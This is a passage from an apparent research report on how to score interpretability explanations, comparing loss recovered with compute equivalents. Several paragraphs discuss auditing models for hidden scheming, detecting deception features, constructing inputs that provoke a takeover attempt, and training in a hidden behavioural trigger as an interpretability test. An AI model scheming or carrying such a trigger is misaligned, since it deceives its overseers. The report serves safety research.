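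They also tried to explain an existing ordinary model by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at every layer. Changing one understood feature in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's output in the expected direction, for example from a double to a single quotation mark. With bridges, researchers could run some layers of the ordinary model and substitute the sparse model for the rest. The combination would be a replacement model in the usual sense, and its loss would give a compute equivalent that can be compared with those of autoencoders and parameter decompositions. The team has tried bridges only on small four-layer models and describes the results as preliminary.

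## Whether ninety percent recovered means most of the computation is understood

Replacement models often recover more than 90 percent of the loss, but the published compute equivalents for sparse explanations lie between about 9 and 25 percent. Researchers seem to understand most of what a network computes if judged by loss recovered, but not if judged by compute equivalent. Neither measure counts computations directly, so whether most of the computation is understood depends on how loss relates to it.

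### The sceptical argument

The case against reading 90 percent as "most" comes from the sceptical side of the December 2023 dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. A much weaker model also recovers more than 90 percent of the loss.
2. What the stronger model adds therefore lies in the last few percent.
3. An explanation that predicts only as well as the weaker model may leave out everything the stronger model adds.
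4. So a score of 90 percent does not show that researchers understand most of the stronger model's computation.

A much weaker model can recover more than 90 percent of the loss. In the running example, the full model has a loss of 2.00 nats, and an ordinary model trained with 1 percent of the compute has a loss of about 2.32. The weaker model recovers 97 percent of the loss against a baseline of 13 nats and 94 percent against a baseline of 7 (own calculation). The remaining 3 to 6 percent is the entire improvement in loss from the other 99 percent of the compute.

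Using the loss to infer what an explanation leaves out is more contentious. One participant worried that an explanation of 90 percent of GPT-4's performance would cover only things that presented no safety concern. The participant added that the explanation might turn out to include a lot that is specific to GPT-4, but the score can't show whether it does. A 90 percent explanation could therefore be good, or it could explain nothing beyond what a weaker model can do.

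This matters for the uses the sceptics had in mind, which included auditing a model for scheming (pretending to share its developers' goals while pursuing others) and supervising superhuman models whose actions people can't follow. Both uses depend on abilities that weak models lack.

The dialogue also gives an example of how much the share of loss recovered can differ from the share of computation explained. One participant guessed that "they do induction" might be less than 1 percent of a full explanation of induction heads, but that replacing the heads with a short program that does strict induction would recover 10 to 20 percent of the loss relative to mean ablation.

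### Thresholds of 98 and 99 percent

By the dialogue's estimate, an explanation of GPT-4 has to recover about 98 percent of the loss relative to a unigram or bigram baseline to do better than GPT-3.5. Greenblatt put the threshold for a useful explanation of a large model at about 99 percent, based on "napkin math" that the dialogue doesn't include.

Greenblatt's August 2023 standard is stricter. It requires explaining 90 percent of the "bits of optimization" in almost any randomly chosen part of the model, and the unexplained bits must be no more or less important than the explained ones. Greenblatt expected such an explanation to be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

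The table compares these standards for an original loss of 2.00 and a baseline loss of 7.00, using the 2022 DeepMind constants and treating "bits of optimization" as training compute (own calculations).

| Standard | Loss recovered | Loss gap (nats) | Compute equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety percent of the loss | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Estimated level of GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0.1 | 16% |
| Greenblatt's threshold | 99% | 0.05 | 38% |
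| Ninety percent of the bits of optimization | 99.9% | 0.005 | 90% |

An explanation could pass the 99 percent threshold and still leave a loss gap equivalent to losing more than 60 percent of the training compute. The 90 percent standard for bits of optimization allows a gap only a tenth as large.

Neel Nanda, who defended the field in the dialogue, found the GPT-3.5 estimate compelling but was unconvinced that explanations need to recover close to 99 percent. Nanda expects models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, which would make 99 percent very hard to reach. If recovering 99 percent proved necessary, Nanda would be notably less optimistic about mechanistic interpretability.

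### The quantization model

The sceptical argument draws a conclusion about computation from facts about loss. To test that step, we need an account of how much each piece of computation reduces the loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a simple one in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, such as recalling a fact or carrying out an algorithm. They also assume that a network has either learned a skill or not.

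Some skills help with many more tokens than others. If we rank them by how often they are useful, the model assumes that the share of tokens that need skill number k is

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Networks learn the most frequently used skills first. Suppose each token needs one skill, and learning that skill lowers the token's loss from b to a. A network that has learned the first n skills then has a loss of

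L_n = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + constant·n^(−α)

The reducible loss is therefore a power law in the number of skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, this loss is also a power law in model size, with the same exponent α.

Michaud and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. It learned each subtask abruptly but at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

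"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measures how language-model loss falls with size across six Pythia models and finds an exponent of 0.083. It states that if its hypothesis is correct, "understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta", meaning the skills the network has learned. On that view, understanding most of the computation means explaining most of the skills.

### How many skills 90 percent covers

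Suppose the original network has learned K skills and an explanation covers the n most frequently used ones. The baseline is a network with no skills. The values of a and b cancel, and with an exponent of 0.08 the score is

loss recovered = (1 + 2^(−1.08) + … + n^(−1.08)) / (1 + 2^(−1.08) + … + K^(−1.08))

The following table gives the share of skills an explanation has to cover for each score (own calculations).

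| Loss recovered | Share of a billion skills | Share of a million skills |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 400 skills | About 100 skills |
| 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 95% | 8% | 28% |
| 98% | 34% | 59% |
| 99% | 58% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 97% |

With a billion skills, an explanation that recovers 90 percent of the loss covers only 1 percent of them. Recovering another 9 percent takes more than 50 times as many skills as the first 90 percent did. These figures support the sceptics, whose 99 percent threshold is roughly where the explanation first covers a clear majority of the skills.

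The real number of skills is unknown, so a billion is an assumption. The result also depends on the exponent. If it were 0.24 instead of 0.08, fewer than 7,000 of a billion skills would recover 90 percent of the loss, and 1.7 percent of the billion would recover 99 percent. If it were zero, recovering 90 percent would still take only 12 percent of the skills (own calculations). So for any exponent the model allows, an explanation that covers the most frequent skills first would recover 90 percent of the loss with a small minority of a billion skills.

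The result depends much more on the order in which researchers explain the skills. If they explain skills at random, explaining 90 percent of them recovers 90 percent of the loss on average. The most frequent skill alone accounts for 9 percent of the loss that a billion skills remove, so explaining every skill except that one would recover only 91 percent (own calculation). A score of about 90 percent could therefore mean that researchers have explained 1 percent of the skills, or nearly all of them.

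Autoencoders probably fall closer to the pessimistic end. Their training minimises the average reconstruction error, which favours features that appear often over features that appear once in a million tokens. Greenblatt's standard avoids this problem by requiring that the explained parts be chosen at random. The problem can still arise when researchers choose the circuits that look easiest to explain, because frequently used circuits may also be the easiest to find.

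### Does the quantization model describe language models?

Michaud and colleagues tried to find the skills of the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how training on each one would change the weights. They grouped tokens that would change the weights in similar ways. Many groups looked like real skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence.

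Group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, while the scaling exponent predicts −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty of the slope at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible. But they measured the slope only between the 100th and 1,000th largest groups, while the worked example extends the same power law to a billion skills.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" calls discreteness probably its riskiest assumption. The loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Borrowing terms from genetics, the paper calls these tokens polygenic, meaning that several skills contribute to the prediction. It calls tokens that depend on one skill monogenic. The paper concedes that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The sharp drops could also be noise, since there was only one training run at each model size.

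The largest test since then supports sudden learning. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of real text. A typical token's loss stayed level, dropped over a short interval and levelled off again. Models trained with different random seeds learned the same token at similar times, so noise is a less likely explanation.

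The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and recorded the curve's midpoint as the token's learning time. These times roughly followed a power law. The times and one average shape for the drop were enough to reproduce how fast the overall loss fell as training steps, data and model size increased.

This confirms that many local drops can add up to a smooth scaling law, but it doesn't measure how many skills there are. The fitting method allows only one drop per curve, so the fits can't be used to determine whether predicting a token takes one skill or five. Wang and colleagues also counted tokens rather than skills, and a thousand tokens learned late in training could depend on a thousand rare skills or just one.

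Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found a way to separate skills that affect the same token. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answers' digits by their loss curves separated the hundreds from the tens, but not the digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. The researchers then divided each change in loss among directions in weight space. Along one direction, they found a group in which about 90 percent of the digits needed a carry. This suggests that some gradual curves combine the effects of several distinct skills, as Michaud and colleagues proposed, although addition is a much simpler task than predicting text.

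Other work challenges the assumption that skills are independent. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of nine models from four families on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as changing "run" to "running" and then writing it in capitals. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and combined tasks mostly came after their components. The similarity in order disappeared when accuracy was measured relative to each model's own best score.

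A stable order fits the quantization model, but the calculation changes when skills depend on each other. Suppose a prediction needs three skills and fails if any one is missing. An explanation that covers a random 90 percent of the skills would get 73 percent of the predictions right, and it would have to cover about 97 percent of the skills to get 90 percent right (own calculations). A score of 90 percent can therefore understate how much researchers have explained.

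*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists other explanations for the order of learning, such as "domino" effects between tasks of unequal frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which offers one of these rival explanations, reports that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls as parameters increase, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps.

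A power law in loss is also weak evidence for the model, because other theories predict one too. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calculates the exponent for data from how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The calculation uses no list of skills, and its predictions match the measured exponents.

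*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain why a more expressive architecture would learn more efficiently, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends it to cases where model size and data jointly limit the number of skills. Neither paper tests whether networks really learn separate skills. The evidence on how much 90 percent covers supports a long tail of things learned late, but not a particular number of skills in that tail.

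### Equal loss does not mean equal abilities

The sceptical argument compares an explanation with a weaker model because their losses are equal. But researchers derive the explanation from the stronger model, so it could contain things that the weaker model never learned.

The quantization model shows how large the difference could be. An explanation that covers a random 90 percent of a billion skills has the same loss as a small model that has learned only the most frequent 1 percent (own calculation). The explanation includes about 90 percent of the rare skills, which the small model lacks entirely. Its loss is as high as the small model's only because it is missing some of the common skills.

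Real replacement models may not be like this. The weight-sparse models described earlier made mistakes on nearly the same tokens as ordinary models with the same average loss. However, researchers trained those models from scratch, whereas a replacement model makes mistakes because of gaps in an explanation, and those gaps may affect completely different tokens.

Nanda made the earlier argument that a few crucial places account for most of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. More speculatively, Nanda also thought that such places might account for most of the overall difference, and cited the quantization paper.

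The paper by Michaud and colleagues supports this only in part. They found that larger models predict a growing share of tokens almost perfectly. But predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes, and the average loss came mainly from tokens the models still predicted badly, with a loss of 5 to 10 bits (about 3.5 to 7 nats) each.

Concentrated gains would also make the sceptics' problem worse. Suppose that on one token in a thousand, the stronger model gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent and the explanation gives it 1 percent. This raises the average loss by only 0.0045 nats (own calculation). In the running example, a gap that small corresponds to more than 90 percent of the training compute. An explanation could miss every crucial token and still reach the compute figure in Greenblatt's strictest standard. The standard also requires that the unexplained part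 be no more important than the rest, which average loss can't measure.

### Compute is not a count of mechanisms

Defenders can also object to the compute scale. A compute equivalent of 10 percent doesn't mean an explanation covers 10 percent of the mechanisms, because a network may not acquire mechanisms at a constant rate during training.

In the quantization model, rarer skills take more training steps to learn. A network of fixed size that has completed 10 percent of its training has learned about 12 percent of its final skills. If the developer instead cuts compute to 10 percent by reducing both model size and training steps, the share is about 33 percent (own calculations, with an exponent of 0.08). A compute equivalent of 10 percent could therefore correspond to either share, even if the explanation covers skills strictly from most to least frequent.

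If an explanation covered a random 90 percent of a billion skills, its loss would match that of a network less than 1 percent of the way through its training (own calculation). The percentage of loss recovered would then accurately measure understanding, and the compute equivalent would be far too low.

These conversions also rely on the quantization model's account of training steps, the part that *Physics of Skill Learning* found inaccurate. And networks can build mechanisms before the loss reflects them. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually formed useful internal features while still performing poorly, then suddenly mastered the whole task. A checkpoint from just before that improvement would have a high loss even though it already contained much of the final mechanism.

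The compute needed to learn something also depends on the order of the training data. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to texts with many tokens that a model was about to learn, the validation loss fell 11 percent faster. The same loss reduction took less compute, but there is no reason to think it involved fewer mechanisms.

Another reply is that damage from the replacement, rather than missing understanding, causes part of the loss gap. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap with a short extra round of training, but results on other interpretability tests were mixed.

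These objections weaken any claim that a low compute equivalent proves poor understanding. But they don't show that 90 percent recovered means most of the computation is understood, which would require separate evidence about which skills the explanation covers.

### Uses for partial explanations

Nanda's broader reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful, and that an important part or the gist may be enough. A participant suggested monitoring whether features related to deception or murder activate when a model answers an innocuous question. This would miss most deception but could catch obvious cases. The sceptics answered that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, could do the same job without explaining the network.

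A commenter on the dialogue described how a probe might fail. Suppose a model has one feature for "this statement is true" and another for "people believe this statement", and the two agree on every example that researchers can label. A probe trained on those examples could learn either feature. With a rough understanding of the network, researchers could find all the features that fit the labels and accept a statement only when those features agree. They might also notice that one feature depends on others related to social reasoning, and discard it.

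According to the commenter, researchers had already done something similar with an image classifier that relied on misleading cues. They roughly identified which attention heads dealt with texture, colour or location, then removed the ones most likely to respond to the wrong cues. This made the classifier generalise better, and it required neither new labels nor an explanation of 99 percent of the loss.

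Partial explanations are much less useful for showing that a model is safe. If most of a network is unexplained, that part could contain the scheming. One participant thought that even a complete explanation might not be enough, because it would be a huge program whose parts could interact in unexpected ways. They therefore doubted that mechanistic interpretability would ever shift the odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten. Finding evidence of deception could be much easier, for example by constructing inputs that lead a model to try to take over.

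Nanda agreed that proving safety is difficult. Nanda thought that ruling out a deceptive feature by listing all of a model's features would require a standard more like 99.9 percent. Another participant suggested that there is probably no single threshold, since each additional feature explained somewhat strengthens the evidence for safety. The disagreement is therefore about the many uses that don't require proving safety.

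In the comments, one critic argued that researchers should keep studying what their explanation leaves out until they reach 99 percent, as in other sciences. Another commenter replied that existing methods reach that level only by including so much of the network that the explanation is no longer sparse. That commenter expected the networks themselves to be messy, but remained optimistic because practical uses might not need 99 percent.

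### What each side would accept as evidence

Greenblatt described a result that would be very impressive even though it would recover well below 90 percent of the bits of optimization. Researchers would have to explain arbitrary components of GPT-2 medium well enough that, if they did the same for every component, the model would perform as well as GPT-2 small. The components must be arbitrary so that researchers can't select the easiest ones.

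The sceptics would also accept surprising predictions as evidence of understanding. Researchers who understood why a chat model refuses requests should be able to write completely innocent-looking prompts that it refuses. Another test would be to train a model to adopt a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code, then see whether researchers could discover this behaviour from the model's internals and construct examples that trigger it.

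Nanda asked whether an explanation of 20 to 60 percent would count if it led to, say, a new way of getting past a model's safeguards. The answer was that such a result would be welcome, but researchers would have to compare their method seriously with simpler ones. The successful application would deserve the credit, and the mediocre explanation would not be much evidence by itself.

Nanda was open to testing explanations on tasks that smaller models can't do, where a high score would be harder to dismiss. Nanda's optimism depended on the view that partial explanations scoring far below 99 percent could still produce useful results, so repeated failures to get such results would count against it. The dialogue ended without agreement on a single finding that would settle the question.

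Token-level losses would provide a more direct test. Researchers could take a smaller model with the same average loss as the replacement model, and check how the replacement does on tokens that the original predicts well but the smaller model doesn't. If the replacement gets many of them right, it has captured something the smaller model lacks. Researchers could also sort tokens by when the original learned them, using the method of Wang and colleagues. Extra loss mainly on late-learned tokens would suggest that the explanation covers common skills and misses rare ones, as the sceptics fear. If the extra loss were spread evenly across early- and late-learned tokens, recovering 90 percent would be much closer to understanding 90 percent of the computation.

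## What changes the score without changing the understanding

A replacement model's loss depends on more than how well researchers understand the network. Replacing one part of a network can disturb the rest, which raises the loss even if the explanation is right. Conversely, an explanation as complicated as the network can leave no loss gap. Both problems affect loss recovered, compute equivalents and smaller-model equivalents, because researchers calculate all three from the same loss.

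### Damage from substitution

In the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues, Neel Nanda asked whether the performance missing from a replacement model reflects a different algorithm or "clumsiness in our ablations". Nanda thought that any ablation puts the network in a somewhat unfamiliar state. For example, language models rescale their activations between layers, so changing the size of one component's output changes the relative strength of the others. Components may also depend on each other. If one attention head normally cancels part of another's output, an inaccurate copy of the first head leaves some of that part uncancelled.

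One of the sceptics replied that the error might mean the explanation is wrong in some important way. We can't tell the two causes apart from the loss gap, because both raise the loss. One possible test mentioned in the dialogue is to retrain the rest of the network, or learn a linear function on top of the explanation, and see whether the gap closes.

### Are autoencoder errors unusually harmful?

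An experiment from March 2024 seemed to support Nanda's concern. It compared autoencoder reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random points at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the network's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The ratio stayed above two even when the activation was replaced at only one position in the text, so errors accumulating across positions were not the main cause.

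Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced much of this difference to the choice of random points. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, but the random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two activations from unrelated texts and scaled it to the size of the autoencoder's error. At layer 6, these errors did about as much damage as the autoencoder's, but the match was worse at some other layers.

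The autoencoder's errors therefore no longer look abnormal for their size. But adding the difference between two unrelated activations to a third activation can also put the network in an unfamiliar state, so this comparison doesn't rule out the kind of damage Nanda described.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested this more directly by moving an activation step by step towards a target and recording where the network's response changed most steeply. The steepest change came at around step 41 for both real activations and an autoencoder's reconstructions of them, and at around step 52 for random targets. The network therefore responds to reconstructions much as it does to its own activations, at least with a single autoencoder.

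### Retraining the network around an explanation

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) ran a version of the test from the dialogue. They inserted an autoencoder into a language model, froze both, and trained small corrections to the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few parameters. They trained the corrections on 15 million tokens to match the original model's predictions.

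On Google's Gemma-2 models, this closed 30 to 55 percent of the loss gap. In the running example of a model with a loss of 2.00 and a gap of 0.13 nats, the same improvement would raise the compute equivalent from 10 percent to between 19 and 33 percent without changing the autoencoder or its features (calculated for this report with the 2022 constants).

The effect was much larger with several autoencoders. With seven in Llama-3.1-8B, retraining lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. With a single autoencoder, the loss after retraining was 2.25 nats, and the original model's loss was presumably a little lower, so retraining closed roughly 85 to 90 percent of the gap between the model with seven autoencoders and the original (own calculation). Before retraining, the loss was higher with five autoencoders (9.88 nats) than with seven. The two sets were at different layers, but the result suggests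 that much of the loss came from interactions between the autoencoders' errors rather than from the amount of information they discarded.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found an even simpler correction. They kept only the most active neurons in an MLP layer, typically about 50, and set the rest to zero. This badly damaged Gemma 3 4B's predictions. They then trained one matrix, plus a constant, to adjust the layer's output. With this correction, the pruned layer disturbed predictions less than transcoders did, and the result held across several models.

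The likely reason is that pruning interferes with a step in which Gemma 3 rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect this interference, which is one of Nanda's examples. However, the comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because their correction was trained partly to reproduce the model's predictions, whereas standard transcoders are trained only to reproduce the layer's output.

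### Repair or new computation?

Retraining could shrink the gap by repairing damage or by adding computation that nobody has explained. The small amount of training makes repair more likely. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, about 130,000 times as many as Chen and colleagues used for their corrections (own calculation). Chen and colleagues also got much of the benefit by correcting only the layer immediately after the autoencoder.

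The position of the corrections matters too. In the Gemma-2 tests described above, Chen and colleagues changed only the layers after the autoencoder. These layers receive only the reconstruction, so they can't recover information the autoencoder discarded. Any improvement must come from information still in the features.

Retrained layers may learn new ways to use the information an autoencoder preserves. Suppose an autoencoder loses the feature for "this text is French" but keeps features for individual French words. Later layers could learn to infer the language from the words. The loss would fall, although the original network never made that inference. In some other tests, Chen and colleagues also retrained earlier layers. Those layers could learn to produce activations that suited the autoencoder, in which case the features would describe a slightly different network.

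Shabalin and Piotrowski's correction is easier to interpret. Applying a matrix to the layer's output is equivalent to changing what each neuron writes, so it adds no active parts. In Gemma 3 4B, the matrix has about a twelfth as many weights as the MLP layer it corrects (own calculation). The matrix could still compensate for missing neurons. If two neurons usually fire together and only one is kept, the matrix can make the remaining neuron write part of the other's output.

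A linear correction that uses the original activation is harder to justify, because it can restore information the explanation left out. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of an autoencoder's error. Adding that function to the replacement model would make the reconstruction much more accurate without explaining anything more. The transcoder in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* included such a linear path from the layer's input to its output.

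Researchers who retrain around an explanation should report the compute equivalent before and after retraining, and how many parameters they added. They could also train the same corrections around an ablated component. If that recovers nearly as much loss as the original retraining, most of the recovery comes from the corrections rather than the explanation.

### Noise that the network tolerates

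Part of what an explanation leaves out may be noise. A network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so features overlap and unrelated ones become connected. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measures such connections in a one-layer transformer.

Turner and colleagues rewrote the 2.9-million-parameter transformer as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and predictions. They call a connection interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, when the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other connections outweigh it, and the model predicts "E".

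The researchers estimated how much each connection affects the model's predictions, then removed the least effective ones first.

| Connections removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

An explanation can therefore leave out a great deal of interference with almost no increase in loss, so omitted interference can't directly account for much of a loss gap. Leaving out an irrelevant connection doesn't change the loss, and leaving out a harmful one lowers it. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, the harmful ones together raised the loss by only about 8 percent as much as the helpful ones lowered it (own calculation).

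Interference can still cause a gap indirectly if an explanation removes only one of two contributions that cancel. One feature in the model received information about a token's position by two routes, whose contributions added up to a nearly constant value. An explanation that kept only one route would introduce an error that the original model doesn't have.

Whether missing such a cancellation is a failure of understanding depends on the goal. Bushnaq and colleagues hold that two parts are both important if they can be removed together but not separately. This is reasonable for researchers who want to know how the network computes its output, but those who only want to know what it has learned could leave out both.

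The model was still complex after interference was removed. About 50 million connections remained after the 85 percent cut, 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer (own calculation). Turner and colleagues suspect that describing the model with different features would help more than a better way of choosing which connections to remove.

### Perfect scores that explain nothing

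The easiest way to get a perfect score is to describe a network as its own neurons and weights. The replacement model is then identical to the original, and its compute equivalent is 100 percent, but nobody understands the network any better. Any score based on loss therefore needs an accompanying measure of how simple the description is.

The number of active parts isn't enough on its own because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, one could call the whole network a single part and declare the decomposition finished. There would then be one active part per position, compared with an average of 205 in their decomposition. They prevent this by requiring every part to be a rank-one matrix, which can be written with two lists of numbers. Their 205 active parts contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, whereas the single part would contain 28 million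 (own calculation).

An explanation can also use few parts at a time by having an enormous number to choose from. At the extreme, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every example in its training data. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the number of features their transcoders used grew roughly in line with dictionary size, whereas their decomposition used 6,500 to 7,000 parts at all four sizes they tried. Researchers should therefore report the total number of parts in use as well as the number active at each position.

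Adding back whatever the explanation missed, as an error term, also gives a perfect score. Chen and colleagues note that researchers who study circuits of autoencoder features have used error terms to keep the network working. These terms are useful for experiments, but when every feature and the full error term are included, the loss gap is zero however bad the autoencoder is.

Choosing parts to suit one prediction can even produce a score above 100 percent. On the text "The princess lost her crown", the model studied by Bushnaq and colleagues gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They selected 150 active parts to explain this prediction. With only those parts switched on according to their importance, the probability rose to 1.000. When an optimiser also partly switched on other parts to do as much damage as possible, the probability fell to 0.443. The 150 parts therefore don't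 include everything that matters for the prediction, although a test without the optimiser would suggest that they explain it perfectly.

### Compute equivalent against the number of active parts

Almost any explanation improves when it is allowed more parts, so a single compute equivalent is of little use for judging a method. A curve of compute equivalent against the number of active parts is more informative. To plot it, researchers would build several replacement models that differ in that number, measure the loss of each, and convert it to a compute equivalent.

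The following hypothetical example assumes an original loss of 2.00 nats, a loss of 13 nats after zero ablation, and a loss gap that halves whenever the number of active parts quadruples (own calculations with the 2022 constants).

| Active parts per position | Loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered | Compute equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.52 | 95.3% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 0.26 | 97.6% | 2% |
| 256 | 0.13 | 98.8% | 10% |
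| 1,024 | 0.065 | 99.4% | 29% |
| 4,096 | 0.033 | 99.7% | 52% |

Researchers judging by loss recovered would seem to have little reason to go beyond 256 parts, but most of the improvement in compute equivalent comes after that point. They could also ask how many parts an explanation needs to reach a compute equivalent of, say, 50 percent.

A curve also makes it harder to report only the best result. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition has a compute equivalent of 12 percent with about 205 parts per position and 82 percent with all of its roughly 10,000 parts. Their paper already plots the increase in loss against the number of active parts when comparing the decomposition with transcoders, so only the vertical axis would have to change, from loss increase to compute equivalent.

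The horizontal axis also requires a choice of what to count. Bushnaq and colleagues counted active parts per component, then adjusted the count for features that affect several layers, and then counted the parameters in all the active parts. The parameter count is the hardest to manipulate because it shows when an explanation consists of a few very large parts.

The curve obtained by keeping only the network's most active neurons is a useful baseline. A method that can't beat it has not found a simpler description than the neurons themselves. Standard transcoders failed a similar test in Shabalin and Piotrowski's work, because corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did. In the later layers of many models, about half of all transcoder activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron.

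Researchers can draw a similar curve for models trained to be interpretable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues could make the circuits in their weight-sparse models as accurate as they liked by adding connections. Sparser weights gave smaller circuits but less capable models, and larger models improved this trade-off. Keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

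Improving the curve should not be the only goal. Turner and colleagues cite Drori, who replicated the weight-sparse work and found that small, interpretable circuits can still misrepresent how the model computes its answer.

### Explainability as a second axis

An explanation can have few parts without anyone knowing what they mean. Leo Gao, who supports measuring loss gaps in compute, has therefore proposed explainability as a second axis. The test is whether researchers can give necessary and sufficient conditions for each feature to activate. Progress would mean improving either explainability or the compute equivalent without lowering the other.

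The dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues illustrates why both conditions matter. Researchers had found a neuron that seemed to detect French text. One participant objected that it might do "something inexplicable, but only in cases where the text is in French", which would make French text necessary for the neuron to activate but not sufficient. A network can have many neurons like this, and the differences between them may account for much of their usefulness.

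In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose replaced a transcoder's feature activations with predictions based on written descriptions of the features. The compute equivalent fell from about 25 percent to between 10 and 15 percent, roughly the same as setting the layer's output to zero. The descriptions were therefore almost worthless as a replacement for the layer, even though the transcoder itself preserved some of the layer's function.

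The main problem was that the descriptions were not specific enough. The transcoder has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. Predictions that correctly ruled out 99 percent of the inactive features would still wrongly activate more than 300. The actual predictions ruled out about 80 percent, which means about 6,500 false activations (own calculation).

Even the 10 to 15 percent depended on a statistical correction. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the predicted activations of each feature so that large values were as rare as in the real transcoder. Without this step, the replacement did about as well as a model that had barely been trained. The correction greatly changed the score without changing the written descriptions.

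Most researchers use tests of explainability that are easier to run, such as asking a language model to pick out the texts that activate a feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that in many settings, autoencoders get similar scores on such tests whether the transformer has been trained or has random weights, and their reconstruction scores can be similar too. A compute equivalent would not have this problem, because a network with random weights has no training compute to recover.

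## Applying the scale to single components and narrow tasks

The compute equivalents so far apply to whole layers or whole models on ordinary text. Most circuit hypotheses are narrower and concern one attention head, a family of neurons, or a task such as ending a sentence with the right name. No general scaling law covers the loss on such a task, and the general conversion from loss to compute is of little use for a single component.

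Single heads pose the same problem as Gemma's attention layer. Removing one barely affects the loss, so the compute equivalent is high with or without an explanation of the head. Rescaling the compute equivalent gives almost the same figure as loss recovered.

To make the scale more useful, researchers need a task on which the component or circuit makes a large difference. They can then measure how much training the original model needed before it did that task equally well.

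### A compute curve for one task

For a narrow task, the training-curve method uses the loss on the task instead of the loss on ordinary text. Researchers fix a set of prompts and measure the loss on the answers at several checkpoints from the original model's training. They then run the circuit with everything else ablated, measure its loss on the same prompts, and find the point on the curve with that loss. If there are no checkpoints, they can use smaller models trained on the same data.

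The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Network | Task loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Every component ablated | 3.00 | 0% |
| Checkpoint at 1% of compute | 0.90 | 72% |
| Checkpoint at 10% | 0.35 | 91% |
| Circuit alone | 0.30 | 93% |
| Checkpoint at 50% | 0.12 | 99% |
| Full model | 0.10 | 100% |

The circuit recovers 93 percent of the loss, but a checkpoint with a tenth of the training recovers 91 percent. If the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute between the two nearest checkpoints, the circuit's compute equivalent is about 14 percent. Other interpolations give 13 or 19 percent (own calculations). More checkpoints in that range would make the estimate more precise.

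The end of the curve is harder to read because the loss falls by only 0.02 nats in the second half of training and task datasets are often small. If the loss had a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across prompts, the average over 260 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.02 nats (own calculation). Using the same prompts for every network removes some of this noise, but a figure of 70 percent would still be too noisy to mean much.

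The 14 percent is a share of the whole model's training, most of which went into other abilities. The percentage depends on when the model learned this task, so a circuit that scores 14 percent on one task isn't necessarily worse than one that scores 40 percent on another.

### Where a task curve misleads

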